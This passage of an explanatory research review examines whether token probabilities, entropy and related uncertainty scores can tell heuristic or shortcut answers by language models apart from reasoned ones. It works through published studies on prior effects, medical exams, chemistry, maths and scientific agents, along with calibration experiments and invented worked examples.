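P(H | low) = P(low | H) P(H) / [P(low | H) P(H) + P(low | R) P(R)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 1,000 answers, 300 heuristic and 700 reasoned, and that 20% of the reasoned answers (140) have low probability. Suppose also that the weak-knowledge hypothesis holds and 60% of the heuristic answers (180) have low probability. A low-probability answer then has a 180/320, or 56%, chance of being heuristic, compared with 30% for an answer chosen at random.

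If the strong-association hypothesis holds instead, perhaps only 10% of heuristic answers have low probability. That is 30 answers, compared with the same 140 reasoned ones. A low-probability answer is then less likely than average to be heuristic (18% rather than 30%), so treating low probability as a warning sign would be misleading.

| Heuristic answers with low probability | Chance of a heuristic if probability is low | Chance of a heuristic if probability is high |
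|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 18% |
| 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 18% | 33% |

Flagging high-probability answers instead would not help much in the last case. A high probability raises the chance that the model used a heuristic from 30% to only 33%, because most reasoned answers have high probabilities too. The low-probability flag detects heuristics with an AUROC of 0.70 in the top row and 0.45 in the bottom row.

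A real set of questions may contain both weak and strong cues. If half the heuristic answers follow the 60% pattern and half the 10% pattern, 35% of them have low probability, and a low probability raises the chance that an answer is heuristic to 43%. The flag misses nine in ten heuristic answers that come from strong cues, even though it looks useful on average. Its value also depends on how common heuristics are. With the 60% pattern but only 10% of answers heuristic, a low-probability answer has a 25% chance of being heuristic.

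### The prior probability of the answer

An answer's probability also depends on how likely those words were before the model saw the particular question. McCoy, Yao and colleagues, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, use Bayes' rule to explain why this should affect even tasks that have exactly one right answer:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

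The last term is the prior probability of the output. One of the tasks was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Only one message can produce a given cipher text, so P(input | output) should be zero for every other message and the prior should make no difference. But a model estimates P(input | output) imperfectly and gives wrong messages a nonzero probability, so the prior helps determine which message it outputs.

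In one test, the correct message was that some names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model's estimates of P(input | output) are 0.95 for "chanted" and 0.05 for "changed", and that "changed" is 50 times as likely in that sentence. Multiplying each estimate by the word's relative likelihood gives 0.95 for "chanted" and 2.5 for "changed", so "changed" gets a probability of 0.72 and the model chooses it. If the true word were "changed" and the estimates were reversed, the correct word would get a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.28, even though the cipher evidence is equally good in both cases.

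McCoy and colleagues tested this idea with messages that ranged from ordinary sentences to scrambled words. When the messages were encoded with a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely ones and 13% of the unlikely ones. When it reversed a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the effect also appeared in a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 the cipher task, and its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens on unlikely messages.

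These results are about accuracy, and the message probabilities are estimates from GPT-2, a much older model. The results therefore don't directly show what probabilities GPT-4 or o1 gave to their own answers. They do show that the prior can change which answer a model gives, and the same formula implies that the prior should also change the answer's probability.

The prior can also override reasoning that the model has already written down. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time and then write the whole word. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how likely the word was. In their illustration, a model that has decoded the letters S, T, A and Z might still answer "STAY".

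With a shift of four places, GPT-4 worked out every letter correctly for 21 of 100 unlikely strings, but then wrote a different final answer for 14 of those 21. It wrote the right final answer after getting at least one letter wrong for 34 of 100 likely words, but for only one of the 100 unlikely strings. The preference for familiar words therefore produced both right and wrong answers that didn't follow from the written steps. Prabhakar and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-4 was only guessing, because accuracy generally fell as decoding required more steps through the alphabet, which suggests a real but error-prone calculation. Accuracy also rose sharply at a shift of 13, the most common in online text, which suggests memorisation.

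*Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of error in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. When decoding a cipher, the model worked out the letters of "infidel" correctly but then wrote "infield". When it counted letters in a list, its answers were heavily skewed toward multiples of ten. Adding the instruction "do not rely on your prior knowledge" raised its accuracy from 11.5% to 49.2% at counting and from 12.8% to 46.3% at forming acronyms, but only from 31.9% to 34.5% on the cipher.

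Zhang and colleagues then gave a single layer of the model a little extra training. Accuracy rose to 72.3% on counting and above 99% on the other two tasks, for answers that didn't appear in that training. They conclude that the model already had the information it needed, but the prior led it away from the correct answer. The extra training could also have taught the model the tasks, and it did improve multiplication somewhat, where the prior should matter little. But the gains were much larger on the tasks where the model had been giving common answers instead of correct ones. The effect of the added instruction is harder to explain as new learning, since the instruction contained no information about how to count.

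This is a problem for the weak-knowledge hypothesis. If a model can give a familiar but wrong answer even when it has the information for the right one, heuristic use doesn't always indicate weak knowledge. But this doesn't establish the strong-association hypothesis, because these experiments compared accuracy, not the probabilities of heuristic and reasoned answers.

### Common words and common wording

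The prior affects ordinary text as well as ciphers. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested how well three simple measures could predict the log-probabilities that models gave to words in web sentences:

- how often the word occurs in a large body of text
- how often it follows the four words before it
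- how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words, measured with word embeddings

They combined the three in a linear regression and applied it to more than 1,400 versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. At its peak, the regression explained 86% to 98% of the variance in log-probability, depending on the model. This peak came early in training, when models relied most on word frequency. The regression explained less of the variance later, but always at least half after the first few dozen training steps (slightly more steps for the two smallest models).

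A high log-probability can therefore reflect a common word, a familiar phrase or a related topic. Correct continuations are often common, so even a model that understood a sentence perfectly would give probabilities that correlate with all three measures. The correlations don't show that models merely look up these statistics. The measures' fit fell furthest in the largest models, which also did better on standard benchmarks, so their predictions probably reflected more complex information. The models had also been trained only to predict text, and the test words weren't answers to questions.

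Alternative wordings can also lower an answer's probability. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) give the example of a coin toss, where a model certain of the outcome might still split its probability between "heads" and "the coin landed on heads". Semantic entropy solves this simple case by grouping replies by meaning, but it is unclear which group a reply such as "probably heads" belongs in.

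A model's overall confidence is partly separate from its choice of answer. Stolfo and colleagues found a group of "entropy neurons" in the last layer that make the next-token distribution more or less spread out while barely changing which token ranks first. When a passage repeated earlier text, these neurons lowered the model's confidence that the repetition would continue, which limits the loss if it doesn't. Copying is a crude heuristic, so here a model has learned to lower the probability of a heuristic prediction. But these neurons could also cause two answers produced in much the same way to have different probabilities.

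### Are token probabilities about the world?

Wagner and Abend argue that researchers should not treat token probabilities as the probabilities of events or facts. They distinguish between how often people write something, which response a model should give, and how likely something is to be true.

A language model's first stage of training teaches it to match the text it sees. People don't report events in proportion to how often they happen, so the resulting probabilities don't match the world. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

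Later training teaches the model to give good responses, which changes what its probabilities should be. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a model has to predict the next toss. If it answers "heads" 70% of the time, it will be right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of tosses. If it always answers "heads", it will be right on 70%. The best predictor therefore gives the token "heads" a probability of 1, even though the chance of heads is 0.7. Training that rewards individual responses has a similar effect, because a model gets the most reward by always giving the highest-scoring response. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, so the probabilities may stay below 1.

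On this view, a model that gives its answers a probability of 0.99 but is right 70% of the time has not necessarily misjudged its chances of being right. Wagner and Abend call the usual interpretation a "category error". They recommend asking models to state probabilities in their replies, though they admit that stated confidence is often poorly calibrated too.

Their argument also complicates the coin-flip result, in which the models gave "heads" a probability near 1. Toney-Wails and Wails treat this as a failure to match the odds of a fair coin. An association with the word "heads" may explain why the models chose it over "tails", but training to give a single best response could explain why its probability was so close to 1. If that training raises the probability of every chosen answer, answers reached by reasoning will also have probabilities near 1, and a high probability will reveal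 little about how the model reached its answer.

Token probability can help detect heuristics without being a probability about the world, as long as it differs between heuristic and reasoned answers. Inflating the probabilities would not change the AUROC if their order stayed the same. For example, if later training multiplied every score gap by four in questions with two possible answers, probabilities of 0.60 and 0.70 would rise to 0.84 and 0.97, but the second answer would still rank above the first. Stolfo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which token probabilities roughly matched accuracy on question-answering tasks, so these probabilities can carry useful information about errors despite the theoretical objection.

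Given this reply, researchers would have to show by experiment that probability separates heuristic answers from reasoned ones, and that the difference has the same direction on new tasks. A cutoff chosen on river comparisons, where fame may favour an answer only slightly, could mistake heuristic answers for reasoned ones, and the reverse, on riddles, where memorisation may favour an answer very strongly.

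## If low probability predicts errors, does it also detect heuristics?

Models tend to give wrong answers lower probabilities than right ones, and some of the clearest evidence comes from specialist subjects such as medicine. But these experiments sorted answers by whether they were right, not by how the model reached them. They support using token probability to find heuristics only if the answers a model reaches by heuristics are largely the same as the ones it gets wrong.

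### Medical exam questions

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing exam. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and six open models from the Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 families. Each model had to reply with only the letter of its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The study compared how well the probability of the letter and the stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right.

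Stated confidence was a poor predictor because it hardly varied. Typical values ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1-70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5 got only about 60% of the questions right. Answer probabilities were also high but varied more. When a model was wrong, it often spread its probability over several answer letters. For each model, the researchers found the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the results for five of the nine models.

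| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, answer probability | Accuracy above probability cutoff | Accuracy below cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

Answer probability predicted errors better than stated confidence did in all nine models. It worked about equally well on basic science and clinical questions, and entropy over the possible answer letters did no better. Averaging probability over every token in the reply did worse. For Llama 3.1-70B, it lowered the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.77, presumably because most of those tokens belonged to a fixed template.

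The advantage also held on exams from mainland China, Taiwan, France and India, but the signal was sometimes weak. On the mainland Chinese questions, the AUROC was only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8B. Answer probability generally predicted errors better in more accurate models.

Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that a model gives nearly all its probability to one answer when it knows the answer, and spreads it out when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Their results fit this explanation, which resembles the weak-knowledge hypothesis, but they would also fit a model that used heuristics for many of its right answers. Suppose a model has learned to answer "lupus" whenever a question mentions a butterfly-shaped rash, whatever else the question contains. It would often be right, and its answers would probably be above the cutoff.

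About 13% of GPT-4o's errors (roughly 36 answers) and 37% of GPT-3.5's (roughly 370) were above the cutoff too. A strong but misleading cue or a thoroughly learned false fact could have produced some of these confident errors. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't vary the cues and the models wrote no reasoning.

### Finding the weak step in a chemistry problem

Longer problems require a choice of where to measure probability. *ChemAU* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each step of a model's solution to a chemistry problem and uses a second model to help when a step looks uncertain. One example is to find the number of moles in 80 grams of "Yellow Prussiate of Potash", an old name for potassium ferrocyanide, K₄[Fe(CN)₆]. The model treated it as potassium ferricyanide, K₃[Fe(CN)₆]. It then divided 80 by the molar mass of the wrong compound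 and got 0.243 moles instead of about 0.217.

The probability of the wrong name rose from 0.72 in the first step to 0.81 in the second and 1.0 in the third. A fixed cutoff of 0.75 would flag only the first step, although all three depend on the same mistake. A cutoff of 0.7 would flag none of the steps. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 would flag the second step too, but it would also flag many correct steps that contain an unusual word.

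Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to the rarity of chemical terms in general text. A term starts with a low probability because it is unfamiliar, then becomes more probable as it recurs in the solution. Copying could explain much of this, since a model that has already written "potassium ferricyanide" is likely to repeat it. In either case, the 1.0 in the third step mostly reflects the model's earlier choice and is not evidence that the name is right.

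To correct for this, ChemAU makes the test stricter for earlier steps. The uncertainty of step i in a solution with L steps is:

Uᵢ = maxⱼ(−ln pᵢⱼ) + α(L − i)

pᵢⱼ is the probability of the jth token in the step, so the first term depends only on the least likely token. The second term adds a constant α for every step that remains. If α were 0.1 (an invented value) and the wrong name were the least likely token in each step, the three steps would score 0.53, 0.31 and 0. A cutoff of 0.5 would flag the first step, where the mistake began.

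The constants in the paper's appendix, −0.08 for α and −1.5 for the cutoff, don't fit this formula. They make sense if the signs are reversed, so that ChemAU flags a step when its lowest log-probability, minus 0.08 for every remaining step, falls below −1.5. On that reading, the first of three steps would need a token with a probability below about 0.26 to be flagged, so the wrong name, at 0.72, wouldn't trigger the test by itself.

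ChemAU sends each flagged step to a small model trained on chemistry facts, which supplies a correction, and the original model continues from there. On chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a general multiple-choice benchmark, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 27% to 54%. The adjustment for position improved accuracy by up to 9.7 percentage points over using the least likely token alone. But with the same cutoff, the adjustment can only add flagged steps, so part of this gain could come from using the chemistry model more often. Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final answers, not how well the score separated wrong steps from right ones.

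In the potash example, low probability coincided with a gap in the model's knowledge. The model made a valid calculation from a false fact, which is domain reasoning that went wrong. A heuristic detector should flag that solution only if the model picked the compound by a surface cue, such as the similarity of the two names.

### Moments of instability

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, looked for a different sign of trouble, a moment when a model's next-token probabilities become unstable. For each token, they added two quantities:

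Iₜ = Dₜ + Hₜ

Hₜ is the entropy at token t. Dₜ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the distribution has changed since the previous token:

Dₜ = ½ Σ pₜ ln(pₜ/m) + ½ Σ pₜ₋₁ ln(pₜ₋₁/m)

Here, pₜ and pₜ₋₁ are the two distributions and m is their average. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and ln 2 (about 0.69) if they have no tokens in common. The score for a whole solution is its highest Iₜ.

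Suppose a model is certain that the next word is "is", writes it, and then splits its probability evenly between "18" and "24". The two distributions don't overlap, so the divergence is 0.69. The entropy of the second distribution is also 0.69, so the instability, which is their sum, is 1.39. If the model had been certain of "18", the entropy would have been zero but the divergence would still have been 0.69. Consecutive words are usually different, so the divergence is often large even when nothing is wrong.

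In a test of Llama-3.2-1B on 300 school maths problems, divergence alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.51, entropy alone with 0.65, and the two together with 0.66. The instability score therefore mostly measures the most uncertain moment in a solution.

Chen and colleagues then tested six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on larger datasets. The AUROC for errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 on 1,319 problems from GSM8K, and from 0.57 to 0.68 on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. Longer solutions have more chances to contain an unstable moment, so the researchers also calculated the GSM8K scores from only the first 50 tokens, which lowered the range to 0.57–0.65. The signal is real but modest, and weaker than the best results on the medical questions.

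High uncertainty wasn't always a bad sign. In 100 solutions by Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 46% when the instability peaked in the first quarter of the solution and 14% when it peaked in the second half. Only 14 solutions had late peaks, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The researchers suggest that an early peak can occur when the model abandons a bad approach and still has time to find a better one. If this explanation is right, some low probabilities result from good reasoning, and a detector that treats every low probability as a sign of a heuristic would flag them.

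The signal also misses errors that a model makes without any unstable moment. Chen and colleagues call these "stable-but-wrong" and say they are often consistent with gaps in knowledge or spurious heuristics. They didn't label the cause of any error, so this is a plausible conjecture. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) also notes that a model can stay highly confident in a wrong prediction when a strong shortcut is present. If many heuristic errors are like this, a measure of instability will be least sensitive to the errors that a heuristic detector needs to find.

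On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, the signal reversed almost completely. The AUROC for errors was 0.05, meaning that right answers nearly always had higher instability than wrong ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to stable but wrong answers, but Llama-3.2-1B got only about eight of the 300 questions right, far fewer than guessing would give. Their strict answer format probably caused many of the failures. The result shows that the signal can change direction, but it is weak evidence about logic questions in general.

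### Scientific agents

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) more directly addresses how models reason, because it examined their methods as well as their results. The study ran AI agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. An agent is a model that repeatedly calls tools and reads their output until it finishes a task. In workflow tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, the steps are well defined. In hypothesis-driven tasks, such as identifying the ions in an unknown sample, the agent has to propose explanations, choose experiments and revise its ideas.

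The researchers recorded log-probabilities for one of their three models, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. They averaged the log-probability of the most likely token at each step over all messages and runs in each domain. The average was about −0.27 for identifying ions and for working out molecular structures from spectra. It was also −0.27 for planning chemical syntheses, which the study classes as strategic rather than hypothesis-driven. In three workflow domains (molecular simulation, building surfaces for catalysis studies, and training models to predict material properties), it was −0.22 or higher. The difference is small, since exponentiating these averages gives typical probabilities of about 0.76 and at least 0.80.

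Agents needed more help in domains with low average log-probabilities. Each agent started from the first steps of an earlier successful run and continued from there. In workflow tasks, one or two steps were enough to improve on the usual success rate. In the three domains with the lowest log-probabilities, agents improved only when they received nearly all of the steps. Average probability therefore seems to reflect how hard a domain is for the model.

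The lower probabilities in some domains don't show that GPT-OSS-120B relied on heuristics more there, because the study has no label for heuristic use and a domain-wide average can't supply one. Suppose that heuristic messages have an average log-probability of −0.30 and reasoned ones −0.15. If 80% of messages in hypothesis-driven tasks are heuristic and 40% in workflow tasks, the averages will be −0.27 and −0.21. They will be the same if heuristic messages average −0.15 and reasoned ones −0.30, and 20% of messages in hypothesis-driven tasks are heuristic and 60% in workflow tasks. These averages are therefore compatible with both the weak-knowledge and the strong-association hypotheses.

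The type of text could also explain the difference, even if the agents reason in the same way. An agent that works out molecular structures has to write many unusual chemical strings, while one that runs a standard simulation repeats familiar commands.

Ríos-García and colleagues did label some features of the agents' reasoning. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to mark where each agent stated a hypothesis, gathered evidence, ran a test or changed its mind. On a sample of 25 runs, its labels agreed with those of human experts about 96% of the time. The labels show two common failures, and these point in opposite directions:

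| Type of task | Average log-probability | Runs in which the agent ignored evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | about −0.20 | 82% |
| Strategic | −0.27 | 66% |
| Hypothesis-driven | about −0.27 | 60% |

Agents ignored evidence most often in the tasks with the highest probabilities, but they made untested claims in 63% of runs in hypothesis-driven tasks, compared with 53% overall. Low probability therefore went with more untested claims but less ignored evidence. Neither failure is the same as using a heuristic. For example, an agent that follows a standard procedure may not need to react to every result. The labels also combine several models, while the log-probabilities come from only one. Still, this is the closest the study comes to comparing probability with the quality of reasoning.

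### How much error detection can contribute

A simple calculation shows how far a good error detector can go towards finding heuristics. Suppose that probability depends only on whether an answer is right. Right heuristic answers then have the same range of probabilities as right reasoned ones, and the same is true of wrong answers. Let A be the AUROC for detecting errors, e_H the error rate of heuristic answers and e_R the error rate of reasoned ones. The AUROC for detecting heuristics is then:

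0.5 + (A − 0.5)(e_H − e_R)

Setting A to 1 gives the earlier formula for a perfect error detector. The table instead uses the AUROC of 0.87 that Bentegeac and colleagues found for GPT-4o and the 0.71 that Chen and colleagues found for their best model on GSM8K. The error rates in the table are invented.

| Error rate of heuristic answers | Error rate of reasoned answers | Heuristic AUROC if A = 0.87 | Heuristic AUROC if A = 0.71 |
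|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 25% | 0.44 | 0.47 |

In the first row, even the stronger error detector is barely better than guessing at detecting heuristics. In the last row, where the heuristic is more accurate than reasoning, both detectors are more likely to flag reasoning than the heuristic.

Probability could detect heuristics better than the table suggests if heuristic answers had lower probabilities than equally correct reasoned answers. It could do worse if a strong cue gave heuristic answers higher probabilities. Testing this would require comparing right heuristic answers with right reasoned ones, and wrong heuristic answers with wrong reasoned ones. The studies of medicine, chemistry, maths and scientific agents don't allow this comparison because none of them labelled individual answers as heuristic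 or reasoned.

*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* does not rely on probability alone even to judge correctness. It computes the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a diagnosis, but treats this as only one part of a wider assessment because it may reflect fluent wording or the model's preferences.

### The reliability paradox

In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) tested more directly whether probabilities that predict errors also reveal heuristics, by measuring calibration and shortcut use in the same models. They further trained five older language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight tasks that involve sorting short texts into categories, such as assigning news stories to topics, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and detecting hate speech. These models assign probabilities to categories rather than to the next word,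 but calibration works the same way.

To decide whether a prediction relied on a shortcut, the researchers combined two measurements. The first, called integrated gradients, estimates how much each word contributed to the prediction. It starts from a blank input, moves towards the real text in m small steps, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F(b + (k/m)(x − b))/∂xᵢ

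Here x is the real input, b is the blank one and F is the model's output for the predicted category. For example, if F were 3 times a number for "awesome" plus 1 times a number for "this", and both numbers went from 0 in b to 1 in x, "awesome" would contribute 3 and "this" would contribute 1. The researchers kept the three words that contributed most to each prediction.

The second measurement, local mutual information (LMI), shows how closely a word is tied to a category across the whole dataset:

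LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × ln[p(y | w) / p(y)]

Suppose half of all film reviews are positive, but 80% of the exclamation marks are in positive ones. The logarithm is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If exclamation marks in positive reviews make up 1% of the data, the LMI is 0.0047. A rare word that appears only in positive reviews has a larger logarithm, 0.69, but if it makes up 0.05% of the data, its LMI is only about 0.0003. LMI therefore tends to be higher for common words. For each category, Bihani and Rayz took the 5% of words with the highest LMI. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if its most influential words included words from that list.

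They report that better-calibrated models tended to rely more on shortcuts. In the grammar task, for example, BERT had the lowest calibration error (0.11) and the largest share of shortcut predictions (67%), while DeBERTa and BART both had an error of 0.22 and a share of 54%. But the pattern doesn't hold for every task. When the models sorted questions by type, BERT had both the largest share of shortcut predictions (97%) and by far the highest calibration error (0.39). In irony detection, DeBERTa ranked highest on both.

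A comparison between two tasks is more informative:

| Task | Predictions counted as shortcuts | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | 92–97% | 0.01 |
| Detecting hate speech | 92–95% | 0.36–0.48 |

The models appeared to use shortcuts about equally often when identifying the topics of news stories and when detecting hate speech, but their calibration was very good on the first task and very poor on the second. Bihani and Rayz explain that the shortcuts usually led to the right topic for news stories, but often to the wrong answer for hate speech. On this account, calibration error depends on whether a shortcut works on the test questions, so a low calibration error doesn't show that a model avoids shortcuts.

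The percentages are less convincing, because the method detects words associated with a category without showing whether the association is incidental. It counts "awesome" as a shortcut for a positive review, although the word is also good evidence that the reviewer liked the film. Words such as "President" and "Minister" are reasonable clues that a story belongs under world news. They become shortcuts in the strict sense when a model relies on them even though the story belongs elsewhere. One model put a story about diplomatic relations between the United States and "oil-rich" Venezuela under business, apparently because of the word "oil". The true share of news predictions that relied on incidental cues is probably well below 92%.

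### Calibration after unlearning

Shukla and Modi (2026), in *Calibration vs Decision Making*, applied the same approach to Llama-3.1-8B, a model that generates text. They studied unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses specific information. They first taught the model facts from TOFU, a dataset about fictional authors, so it couldn't have learned them before the experiment. They then used several methods to remove the facts about 1%, 5% or 10% of these authors. Finally, they asked multiple-choice questions about the remaining authors and used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence.

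Before learning about the authors, the model had an accuracy of about 26%, close to chance, and a calibration error of about 0.52. Afterwards, its accuracy was almost 70% and its calibration error was about 0.04. Although calibration improved greatly, the share of answers that the researchers counted as relying on shortcuts rose only from 80% to 85%.

After unlearning, a high shortcut share occurred with both good and poor calibration. When the researchers used direct preference optimisation to remove 10% of the authors, the calibration error on the remaining authors stayed low, at 0.05, while the shortcut share rose to 92.5% and accuracy fell to 48%. Gradient ascent produced the same shortcut share but a calibration error of 0.21. When they removed only 1% of the authors, every method gave a calibration error of about 0.03 and a shortcut share of 85% to 87.5%.

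These shares are even harder to interpret than those of Bihani and Rayz. Shukla and Modi considered the ten most influential words in each question instead of three, which makes a match with the shortcut list more likely. A model that knew nothing about the authors scored 80%, so the test flags most answers however the model reaches them. In one example, the model correctly answered a question about how an author's family influenced his writing, and the test flagged the words "does" and "about", which probably do not explain the answer.

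For this reason, Shukla and Modi treat only the changes in the share as meaningful. But these changes are small. Every share they report is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be with 40 examples. If they used 40, the rise from 85% to 92.5% is a difference of three answers. The study's strongest evidence is that calibration error fell by more than 90% while the apparent use of shortcuts hardly changed.

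### A perfectly calibrated shortcut

A hypothetical example avoids the problems of measuring shortcuts because we specify how the model chooses answers. In the earlier example, a model always picks the more famous name. If this cue is right on 90% of a set of questions and the model gives every answer a probability of 0.9, its calibration error is zero, even though it uses no domain reasoning.

Now suppose the model answers a second set of questions, on which the cue is right only half the time. It still follows the cue and gives every answer a probability of 0.9, so the calibration error is now |0.5 − 0.9| = 0.4. Only the cue's accuracy has changed; the model uses the same method and assigns the same probabilities.

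A second model might use domain reasoning, get 90% of both sets right and also give every answer a probability of 0.9. Probability could not separate the two models' answers, so the AUROC for detecting heuristics would be 0.5 on either set. Only accuracy on the second set would distinguish the models. To measure it, researchers need the right answers and otherwise similar questions on which the cue no longer works.

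Medical imaging has a real case of this kind. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays can learn to detect the drain instead. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) tests such a model on a balanced set of images and describes the shortcut as a calibration problem, in which the model is overconfident for one group of patients and underconfident for the other.

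Suppose that in the hospital's usual data, 90% of patients with a drain and 10% of those without one have a collapsed lung (the numbers are invented). A model that gives the two groups probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 is perfectly calibrated on that data. In a balanced test set, where half of each group has a collapsed lung, its probability is 0.4 too high for patients with a drain and 0.4 too low for the rest. If the groups are the same size, its average probability is still correct at 0.5, so the shortcut shows up only when researchers check the groups separately, which they can do only if they already suspect the drain.

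## Why can a shortcut make a wrong answer look certain?

The strong-association hypothesis is true only if training can push an unsupported answer's probability close to 1. This is hard to test on an ordinary model because its training text contains many cues of unknown strength. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* instead trains small models on facts about invented people, so that the researchers could set the strength of one cue exactly.

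### Invented people with informative surnames

The researchers generated profiles of 20,000 people, each with six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the employer's city. One of them, Gracie Tessa Howell, was born in Camden, New Jersey, studied biomedical engineering at Buena Vista College and works for UnitedHealth Group in Minnetonka. The researchers trained models similar to GPT-2 on 50 differently worded texts about each of the first 10,000 people, then on 30 questions and answers about each of 5,000 of those people. They kept the second 10,000 for testing.

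Every surname had a matching value for the attributes, much as surnames ending in "-kov" suggest a Russian birthplace. With probability ρ, a person received the value that matched their surname. Otherwise, the value was chosen at random from all possible values. The strength of the link therefore ranged from ρ = 0, where a surname gave no information about the value, to ρ = 1, where it fully determined the value.

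For the main test, the researchers took 2,000 people from the training texts and changed each one's middle name to create an unknown person. They asked the model for the birthplaces of both groups and tested whether various measures could distinguish answers about known people from answers about unknown people. They counted every answer about an unknown person as a hallucination, the usual term for a fluent statement that is false or has no basis.

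The test therefore concerns whether the model had any record of the person, rather than whether its answer is wrong, since a stranger has no true birthplace. This is closer to testing how the model reached its answer, because it can't recall a stranger's birthplace and has to rely on something else, such as the surname. For known people, the label is a less reliable sign of the model's method, because at a high ρ the surname and the stored fact usually give the same city.

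### How a surname produces a confident guess

Suppose that the surname Brenkov matches the city of Kazan, that there are 100 possible cities, and that ρ is 0.9 (the name and numbers are invented). A new Brenkov then has the following chance of coming from Kazan:

P(Kazan | Brenkov) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/100 = 0.901

If the training texts describe 100 Brenkovs in 50 wordings each, about 4,500 of the 5,000 texts pair the surname with Kazan. Training on each of these texts raises the score of "Kazan" after that surname. The model has never seen Mira Tessa Brenkov, but her surname still raises the score when a question is about her. A model that has learned the pattern well will give "Kazan" a probability of about 0.9.

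| ρ | Probability of "Kazan" for a stranger | Entropy over the 100 cities (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 2.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.901 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the model gives remembered birthplaces a probability of about 0.97, almost any cutoff separates them from strangers' birthplaces at ρ = 0. At ρ = 0.9, the cutoff has to fit between 0.90 and 0.97, and small changes in probability caused by wording can easily push answers across it.

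As in the reliability paradox, a model can be well calibrated and still use a shortcut. The model gives "Kazan" a probability of 0.901 for every new Brenkov, which is right because about 901 of every 1,000 would come from Kazan. But "Kazan" is wrong for the other 99, and no probability cutoff can separate them from the rest.

### What happened to the detectors

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* tested five kinds of measure:

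- perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the phrase "the Danube river" with a mean of 0.71 has a perplexity of about 1.41
- the entropy of the next-token distribution
- the same entropy within a short sliding window of text
- an attention score, computed from the similarity maps inside the model's attention layers
- linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations

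Some of these worked well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and at ρ = 0.9 most could no longer pick out the strangers with reasonable precision. Accuracy, AUROC, and the share of strangers caught when the researchers allowed false alarms on 5% of known people all declined. The models' answers about strangers also matched the surname rule more often as ρ rose, which is good evidence that the models were using it.

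Similar names can't fully explain why the detectors failed at high ρ. A model might have confused a stranger with the original person because only the middle name differed, but the names were just as similar at ρ = 0, where some detectors worked. The detectors also failed at high ρ on SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters that the researchers trained further, even though the strangers in that test were entirely new people.

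The wording of a question can also act as a cue. In another experiment, the researchers linked questions about profession to a fixed wording. Perplexity's AUROC was about 1.0 when there was no link and fell sharply as the link grew stronger. Most of the other measures also got worse.

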